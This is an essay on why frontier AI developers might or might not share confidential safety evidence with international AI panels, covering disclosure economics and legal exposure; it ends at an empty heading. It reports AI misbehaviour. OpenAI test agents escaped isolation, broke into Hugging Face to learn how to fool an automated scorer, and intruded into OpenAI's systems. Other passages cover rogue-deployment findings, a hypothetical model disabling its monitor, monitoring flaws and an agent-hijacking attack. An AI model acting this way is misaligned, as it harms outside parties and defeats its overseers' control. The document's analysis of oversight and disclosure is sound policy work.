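# Why frontier AI developers would or would not share confidential evidence with international panels

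## The panels, the evidence they lack and the channels that exist

International scientific panels on artificial intelligence are groups of experts from several countries who assess, for governments, what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. The two main assessments are the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the one by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025.

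Both panels have to describe AI systems that others own. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026. Frontier developers, the firms that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. They test their models before release, keep records of what went wrong and design safeguards against misuse, but they publish only some of this information. Confidential evidence is the unpublished part that bears on risk or capability. Some regulators, including the European Union's, can demand documents, but the panels cannot, so they depend on what developers are willing to show them.

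### The UN Panel

The Panel's legal basis is UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted on 26 August 2025. It provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommended a list of members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The present term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, and the members come from companies, governments and universities, writes Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and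 Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The resolution contains very little about evidence. The Panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research" in one annual summary report and any thematic briefs it considers necessary, and it may "consult informally with external experts". The resolution has no clauses on requesting material from companies, storing what they send, or what happens if a member leaks it. It mentions the private sector once, as a possible donor whose donations must be public.

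The phrase "existing research" probably does not shut out confidential evidence. It does not say "published", so an unpublished test report that already exists could arguably qualify, and a company's engineers could talk to the Panel as external experts. The wording does seem to exclude the Panel running its own tests. But a company's lawyer will want more than an arguable reading, and there is nothing firmer to offer. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, traces the lack of clear rules to the negotiations, where governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague text. The climate panel (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity (IPBES) each have a plenary of all member states that decides on rules of procedure. The founding resolution names no such process for the AI Panel, so its members may be able to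 draft confidentiality rules without waiting for a vote of every government, though it is unclear how much such rules would bind anyone.

The members first met in March 2026 and released their preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The next annual report is due for the UN's yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027.

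The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its preliminary report that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety evaluations themselves. The law compels some disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Each company also defines its own risk thresholds, above which it restricts a model, and no outsider verifies them. Researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to predict whether the answer is honest. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service or its partners' services, so independent experts can check such a classifier on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than customers get.

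The Panel calls for "structured dialogue" between developers, governments and scientists, but does not ask for a right to see company documents. It describes the existing venues (the AI summits, the standards bodies and the industry-led Frontier Model Forum) as partial and ad hoc, and suggests that the UN host the dialogue.

The Panel does not state in its report that it used any non-public material. The 386 references are mainly research papers, official documents, news articles and company web pages. One entry is ambiguous because the bibliography gives no link for it. It is a "company communication" from OpenAI that accompanied a funding round in February 2026, and OpenAI may well have made it public. It supports a sentence about the spread of AI use, so even if it was private, it had no bearing on risk.

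Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel warns against developers' self-assessment but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organizations close to them for its own capability claims, without explaining how it corrects for the source. The report's account of cyberattack capabilities supports this objection. It concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The sources include Anthropic's own announcement and an engineering post by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The UN's knowledge of one of the year's most consequential models is therefore roughly limited to what its developer and a software maker that used it chose to publish. The objection is weaker for the benchmark figures,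 many of which come from Epoch AI, an independent research group. It is also hard to see what else the Panel could have cited. A published method for weighing company evidence would help readers, but it would not produce the missing tests.

### The International AI Safety Report

The nations at Bletchley mandated this series, and the British government commissioned Bengio to chair it, so he leads this assessment and co-leads the other. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one representative, though a British notice last updated in July 2025 gives the number of countries as 30. The representatives advise the chair, and the experts had full discretion over the content.

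The same notice, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), outlines the working principles: openness of process, transparency, inclusion of diverse expertise and evidence-based evaluation. Where experts disagree, the authors should explain why, and they may record dissent. Openness and transparency are hard to reconcile with evidence that a company shares in confidence. A government commission is neither a treaty nor a statute. It gives the authors no power to obtain documents that a company withholds, and it does not by itself protect documents that a company volunteers.

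The two assessments largely agree about what developers hold, because the second drew on the first. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report's second edition for its finding about developer goodwill and for the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either decide now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. Since the two assessments also share a leader, their agreement should count as one expert judgement rather than two.

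### Levels of confidential evidence

"Confidential evidence" covers material that a developer would share on very different terms. A rough way to order it is by what a rival or attacker could do with it after a leak.

1. *Unpublished test scores.* On CyberGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to reproduce known software flaws, the best preview models of 2026 succeeded on 83.1% of tasks. The confidential counterpart is the score of a model still in training, from which a rival could learn how far along the developer is.
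2. *Incident logs.* In 2025 Anthropic published an account of a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers had used its AI. The raw log behind such an account would contain the prompts and the accounts involved, and perhaps the names of victims.
3. *Unredacted risk reports.* An example is the paragraph that a company blacks out because it explains which kind of sabotage by a model its own monitoring would miss.
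4. *Safeguard designs.* If an attacker had the training examples for the filter that stops a chatbot from helping with dangerous pathogens, he could rehearse against a copy until something got through.
5. *Access to an unreleased model.* Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a select group of organizations because the skill that finds flaws for defenders finds them for attackers too. Any additional tester is another way in.
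6. *Weights.* These are the trained parameters, in effect the model itself. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model could run it without the developer's controls and train the safeguards away.

The order is not strict. Revealing something can also expose a developer to lawsuits and trouble with regulators, so the log of an incident in which someone died may be more dangerous to the company than a filter design. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have already made the last level public, but they might keep the first four as secret as other developers do.

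The Panel writes summaries, so it probably could not do much with model weights, the last item on the list, even if a company delivered them. The UN report credits nine rapporteurs and three people who gave editing and drafting support, and mentions no testing staff. Test scores, incident logs and unredacted reports would be more useful. The Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions on several questions, including how far AI helps non-state actors make biological or chemical weapons. Developers run tests on exactly this and publish only part of the results. The Panel also notes that no common standard exists for analysing how people use AI models without invading their privacy, and only the companies have the records of that use.

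### Channels that already exist

Developers give some outsiders access, most regularly two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies before launch. In September 2025 the companies reported that institute staff had also used prototypes and internal documents to attack the companies' safeguards. This access was voluntary and reaches the fourth and fifth levels of the list.

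Private evaluators have similar arrangements. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning traces and answered questions about its training, which METR needed to judge whether its results were meaningful. In return, METR could not publish its write-up until OpenAI's legal and communications staff approved it.

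These channels are narrower than a panel. The developer deals with one government or one contractor, under a law its lawyers know, and can negotiate what the other side may publish. These terms are presumably a large part of why developers share evidence this way, but they also limit what the rest of the world learns from it.

### What a multinational panel adds

The first difference is the members' nationalities. The UN Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany and one each from Russia and Iran. An American developer that sends a technical document to the full Panel is sending it to nationals of all these countries, and US export law may treat that as an export even if every member receives it in New York. The US government has also objected to the Panel. When the Assembly appointed the members, the Inquirer reported, the United States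 criticized both the "nontransparent way" of choosing them and the influence that authoritarian governments might have. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" of that kind, its speaker said. A company that wants the administration's goodwill has to take this into account. The broad membership appeals to most other governments, because a finding that Chinese and American members both accept is harder to dismiss as one country's position.

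The Panel's duty to publish also makes confidential evidence awkward to use. A national institute can test a model, tell the developer what it found and say little in public, but the Panel has to present an annual report that reaches every member state at the same time. If the Panel may read evidence but not cite it, it must either leave the evidence out or state a conclusion and ask readers to take the basis on trust. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish the evidence submissions it receives, which, taken literally, would rule out confidential sharing. The Panel might instead be able to disclose who submitted what kind of material and how much weight it gave that material, while keeping the contents confidential. This would be one way to meet the condition set by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and Dunton (2025), who advise scientific panels to take in private-sector insights "in ways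 that preserve integrity and avoid conflicts of interest".

The Panel also has no regulatory power. The United Nations says it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and its findings do not go through UN review or approval. A developer has less to fear from the Panel than from a regulator that can fine it, though regulators will read what the Panel publishes. The developer also has less to gain, because the Panel cannot approve a product or speed up a licence, and does not have to let a company's lawyers clear the text the way OpenAI's did with METR. If governments want to give the Panel formal terms for receiving company evidence, their next scheduled opportunity is in 2027, when the General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference.

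## The case for sharing: reputation, influence over rules and pressure on rivals

Better terms of reference would make sharing easier, but a developer will still send evidence to a panel only if its board expects the company to gain. An executive arguing for sharing would probably start with credibility. Every frontier developer says it tests its models carefully, and customers and ministers have no good way to tell which ones do. A finding by experts who have read the internal test records should count for more than a press release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, offered a small reward of this kind in its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), which invited companies to "showcase additional information" to the experts who review their safety efforts. The answers were self-reported, but a panel with access to the records could check them.

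Government testers also give developers practical help. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI staff found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* likewise credits government experts with knowledge of intelligence analysis and threat modelling. The UN Panel is unlikely to provide much help of this kind, since it mentions no testing staff, and can mainly offer its name on a finding.

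The executive could also argue that sharing evidence would help the company shape definitions. Each company now decides for itself what counts as an AI incident, or how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Experts who have read one developer's incident logs may well sort everyone's incidents by that developer's categories, and legislators may find it easier to borrow a definition than to write one.

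Anthropic's recent history suggests that a voluntary practice can move towards law quickly. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies, then recommended similar steps. By November, Amodei was proposing embedded evaluators as one of five elements of AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* recounts that Anthropic had earlier backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and that Amodei had then called for mandatory outside testing. A company whose practices become the legal standard has already paid for much of its compliance, unlike its rivals, though critics might call this process regulatory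 capture.

Executives would find it harder to promise their board that one international assessment would replace many national ones. If governments accepted a panel's reading of the evidence, the developer could explain its safeguards once. But the UN Panel cannot approve a product, and governments remain free to run their own tests whatever it finds. The governments most likely to rely on it have no testing institute and ask developers for little now, so their reliance would save developers little work. Until the US, the UK or the EU agrees to drop a request because a panel has dealt with it, answering a panel would add to a developer's work.

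The last argument is that sharing could put pressure on less careful rivals. Amodei calls his version of this the "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name the practice to look like a good fit, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic is pulling its rivals into a race for capability at the same time. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, so a board might discount his account somewhat. A panel that named its contributors would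 at least let recruits and customers compare the companies themselves.

### Why silence can be expensive

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each offered a theory of when this sort of pressure works. They studied sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but cannot lie about it. Both concluded that if buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality, the best sellers disclose first and the others follow.

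Suppose that each developer's safety practice deserves a score between 0 and 100, that scores are spread evenly over this range, and that each developer's confidential evidence would prove its score. Customers and regulators value a developer at its score if they have seen its evidence, and otherwise at the average score of all the developers that haven't shared theirs. If no one shares, every developer is valued at 50, so those above 50 would do better by sharing. Once they have shared, the average for the rest falls to 25, and developers between 25 and 50 would gain by sharing too. The average then falls to 12.5, and the process repeats until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain.

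Frontier developers plainly do not behave like this, and Robert Verrecchia supplied one reason in 1983: disclosure costs something even when the news is good. Let the disclosure cost be 20 points, for secrets that reach rivals and lawyers who read the results. A developer with score *v* gets *v* − 20 if it discloses. If *v* is the score at which developers start to disclose, the silent ones lie between 0 and *v*, and their average is *v*/2. At the threshold the two choices are worth the same:

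*v* − 20 = *v*/2, so *v* = 40.

If disclosing takes 20 points off a developer's score, a developer with a score of 70 gets 50 by disclosing and would get 20 by staying silent. A developer with a score of 30 would get only 10 by disclosing, so it is better off staying silent and getting 20. For any deduction *c* up to 50, the threshold for disclosing is a score of 2*c*, so each extra point deducted raises the threshold by two points.

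| Disclosure cost | Developers disclose above | Value of a silent developer | Share that discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 40% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | none |

If disclosure costs 50, even a perfect developer nets only 50, the same as if it stayed silent like all the others. So no developer discloses, and outsiders can no longer conclude anything from silence.

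In the same calculation, disclosure by the better developers puts pressure on the others to disclose too. If disclosing takes 20 points off a developer's value, one with a score of 55 discloses and nets 35. It would have had 50 if everyone had stayed silent, but once the better developers disclose, staying silent would leave it with only 20. Average net value across all developers falls from 50 to 38, because 60% of them lose 20 points each to distinguish themselves. Only developers scoring above 70 end up better off than if everyone had stayed silent. The argument should therefore persuade the board of a company that is confident of its record, but a middling company is better off if nobody discloses.

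Some benefits of sharing do not depend on the developer's score. If helping to write the definitions is worth 10 points to any developer that shares, it offsets half of the 20 points a developer loses by sharing, and the threshold for sharing falls from 40 to 20.

### What anonymity takes away

Publishing the panel's findings without naming the developers would remove much of the risk of sharing, but also the reputational reward. Suppose a developer has a score of 90 and anonymity cuts the harm it suffers from disclosure from 20 to 5. If the panel names it, it ends up with 70. If the panel names nobody, readers value every developer at the average of 50, so the one that shared ends up with 45, slightly worse than if it had done nothing. It might still share to influence the definitions, which it can do without public credit.

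Findings reported for several developers together also cannot make one developer look safer than the others. In May 2026 METR published a study it carried out with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to the podcast host Wiblin's summary, AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which a model pursues its own goals without permission.

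In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's public models and published named results. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models at least as well aligned as its own, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Such praise is highly credible because it comes from a competitor. But Anthropic also reported "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, so OpenAI had to accept public criticism to get the praise.

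As a compromise, a panel could name its contributors without saying which findings came from whom. Developers would then get credit only for taking part, which a poor performer can do as easily as a good one. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, informed readers might also guess whose results were whose.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested the theory. On 12 September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He wanted a third-party team with "employee-like access" to examine training as well as finished models and to report incidents. He wrote that such a team could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to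 pace AI development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

One company promised disclosure and its closest rival immediately did the same, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. But in their theory the seller shows proof, and in September neither company had shown any. The terms the companies later negotiated are better evidence, and the disclosure cost is visible in them.

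Two unnamed people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve full texts. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews and protection for the reviewers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

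On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrow reviews and needs approval to publish.

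On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive resources including model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes these terms as a voluntary step but complains that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

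The follower gave less than the leader, and even the leader held back its architecture, which would interest competitors far more than most readers of a safety report. This suggests that a board applies Verrecchia's threshold to each kind of evidence separately. Both companies also found ways to reduce the risk of what they did show. Negotiators discussed having staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it chose the arrangement because publishing some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and they give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. An international panel could build on this if developers allowed evaluators to brief it. Otherwise a board may feel that METR has already supplied the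 credibility the panel was meant to bring.

### Access after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had opened its records to outsiders before any of these pledges, after a security incident it had caused. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that two days later OpenAI's president was still declining to give details because the investigation was under way. According to Ticong's *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive publicly asked for the agents' traces (the records of what they had done) and $100 million in computing power.

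On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Largely with the help of AI agents, they read about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents under investigation had exchanged on a board they had improvised inside OpenAI's software. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. After the investigators noted gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler and broader search.

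This was enough to correct press accounts of agents stealing the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not query it, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier message boards, used by agents in training since May, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded several questions, some of which a regulator would probably have asked first: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether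 OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good.

OpenAI also controlled much of what was published. It could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. It also cut some context on how the internal model was trained. METR stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text disclosed. METR also wrote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stood by its substantive claims.

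OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it left out the exact prompt given to the agents and contained no code, unlike Hugging Face's account. But it did disclose that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents were responsible and had missed several warning signs before the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

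The simple theory does not easily explain why a company would volunteer such information, but a 1985 extension by the accounting theorist Ronald Dye does better. Dye pointed out that silence is safer when outsiders are unsure whether a company has anything to disclose. If half of all developers have no test results and disclosure is free, those with scores below about 41 can keep quiet and pass for companies that never ran the test. Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI's admission five days later, made this impossible for OpenAI. Everyone knew that OpenAI had the logs, and outsiders would have assumed the worst about any it refused to discuss. The admissions still had legal consequences, since California later cited the incident in a lawsuit against the company.

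### The objection that firms choose what to show

A sceptical reader can fairly say that OpenAI disclosed all of this on its own terms. It chose the investigators, the dates and the questions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. Similarly, when METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for misuse, before the attack, the scope was deliberately narrow and OpenAI had to approve the published text.

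A defender of voluntary sharing can reply that selective disclosure misleads readers only if they cannot tell that something was left out. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers know what a seller has left out, so they assume the worst about it. METR listed the questions it was not allowed to pursue, so anyone can ask why OpenAI excluded its safeguards. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something that Apollo heard from staff, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

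The reply fails when the omission itself is secret. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether the omissions are harmless or damaging.

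An international panel could avoid this problem without demanding more documents. It could send every frontier developer the same list of requests and publish which requests each developer answered, even if the answers stayed confidential. A developer with a good record could cite it, and the others would have to explain the requests they had not answered.

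## The case against sharing: lawsuits, investigations and securities law

A developer's most senior lawyer would probably object to answering any request from a panel, because lawyers consider how a future opponent could use internal documents. Suppose that in March a safety engineer tests an unreleased model and finds that it switched off the software monitoring it in 6 of 200 runs. She describes this in a two-page memo to her team. The company releases the model in May with a partial fix. In August an agent built on the model breaks into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues.

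### The memo as proof of knowledge

To win a negligence claim in an American court, the hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the damage. The hospital's lawyers could use the memo to show the month in which the company learned of such behaviour, which would weaken the developer's argument that nobody could have foreseen it.

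The memo would also help the hospital bring a product-liability claim. If the hospital argues that the developer failed to warn its customers, the court will usually ask whether the developer knew of the danger or should have known. If the hospital argues that the design was defective, the developer's knowledge matters less, but the memo may mention a safer design that the developer rejected.

Knowledge of a risk can also increase the award. California allows punitive damages, on top of compensation, for conscious disregard of other people's safety. To win them from a company, the claimant generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent was involved. A memo that stayed with the engineer's team may not be enough. But a company is very unlikely to send such a memo to an international panel without an executive's approval, and that approval would show that senior people knew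 what was in it.

Families of people who died after using chatbots have already based lawsuits on company records. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that its moderation software had flagged 377 of his ChatGPT messages for self-harm content and that OpenAI had not intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a similar case in Florida, a federal judge allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide what the company should have known.

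State governments can use the same kind of evidence. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). They allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. In such a case, an internal finding that contradicts the company's marketing could matter even if nobody can trace a particular injury to the problem it describes.

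### How the memo reaches a courtroom

In American civil discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over evidence, the hospital can ask for all documents about the model disabling its monitoring, even if it has never heard of the memo. The developer must produce whatever is relevant, proportionate to the case and not privileged. Once the developer reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must also preserve such documents, and a judge can punish it for destroying them.

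The copyright cases against OpenAI show that a company's promise of privacy to millions of people will not necessarily keep records out of a lawsuit. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, an obligation that ended that September. In November she ordered it to give the news organizations suing it 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI, citing its users' privacy, wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the November order in January 2026. Both orders concerned customers' chats, which the news organizations wanted to search for copies of their articles, so the rulings do not establish that every claimant can obtain every safety memo.

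### Confidentiality and privilege

A non-disclosure agreement binds only the parties that sign it. If a panel signs one and then leaks the memo, the developer may be able to sue the panel, provided it can find a court with jurisdiction. But the agreement does not bind the hospital or the judge. A judge may still order the company to produce a confidential document, and may restrict who reads it, for example to the lawyers and their experts.

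Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold, even from a court, confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court confirmed that employees' communications with company lawyers can qualify, but it held that the privilege covers only the communications, so opponents can still ask about the underlying facts. The engineer wrote her memo to fix a model, so it is almost certainly not privileged, and copying in a lawyer would not change that.

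Work-product protection covers material that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ruled that it did not cover the security firm Mandiant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. Capital One had commissioned the report through outside lawyers, but the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons. A developer that tests every model before release would have the same difficulty protecting its test reports.

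The usual warning that sharing evidence with a panel waives privilege applies to what the lawyers write about the memo, not to the memo itself, which was never privileged. If the company gives the panel its general counsel's advice on its legal exposure along with the test results, it ordinarily loses privilege over that advice, because the panel is an outsider. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave legal bills and minutes to a defence audit agency, and the tax authorities later asked for the same documents. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that MIT had waived its privilege by disclosing them to the agency.

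Companies have asked courts to recognize "selective waiver", which would let them show a document to one outsider and still withhold it from others. One federal appeals court accepted the idea in 1978, but most have rejected it, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Federal evidence rules limit how far a waiver extends to related documents when a company discloses something to a federal agency. An international panel is not a federal agency, so a developer could not count on that limit.

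Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. Courts generally ask whether the company gave the document to an adversary or made it much easier for one to obtain. In a 2010 case, Dow Chemical kept its protection for material it had shown to its auditor, Deloitte, because Deloitte was not a likely opponent and Dow could reasonably expect it to keep the material confidential. A scientific panel is not a likely opponent either. But the UN Panel's founding resolution has no rules for protecting company documents, so a judge might doubt that the developer had good reason to expect confidentiality.

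| Document | Can a court usually order it? | Likely effect of giving it to a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's memo | Yes | No privilege to lose, but more people know it exists |
| Lawyer's advice about the memo | No | Loss of attorney-client privilege |
| Analysis prepared for an expected lawsuit | Only in limited circumstances | Protection may survive if the panel can keep it secret |

A developer can considerably reduce the risk of waiving legal privilege by leaving legal advice out of the test results it shares, much as Anthropic withholds privileged material from METR.

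Sharing also creates a second set of files. Panel members would make notes on the memo, email each other about it and perhaps describe it more alarmingly than the engineer did. A claimant who could not get the developer's copy might try to get the panel's, unless its archives had legal immunity.

### The investigations of 2026

Investigators can pursue outside evaluators as well as developers. On 30 September 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed an investigation that it had begun that summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation covered both developers and METR, an outside evaluator. METR had studied incidents at both companies, so it would be a natural place to look for evidence about them.

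On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that demands to third parties would follow. If a company praises a safeguard in its marketing and an internal memo describes how a model got around it, the FTC could argue that the company deceived its customers.

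The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. By early November it had announced no legal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause. He thought the logs showed systems following instructions, so a developer may get little sympathy for arguing that its agent went rogue.

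The Senate inquiry into OpenAI is a more direct example for the general counsel, because a senator used the company's voluntary disclosure against it. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September about the Hugging Face attack. He cited METR and Redwood's report and argued that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and had let the tests continue. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the investigators had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. A hostile reader might ignore a panel's careful wording too.

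Hawley also complained about the redactions and asked 16 questions, requesting answers and documents by 1 October. In the House, Representative Greg Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release. *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then given House members only some of the incident logs they had requested, a week late. OpenAI's partial disclosure therefore gave its critics evidence without satisfying them.

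Congress may soon press developers harder. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will take control of both chambers, and gain the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027. Casar will then be in the majority. Congressional committees have long maintained that attorney-client privilege does not bind them, so developers might have to hand over even their lawyers' advice.

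### The Medicare portal breach

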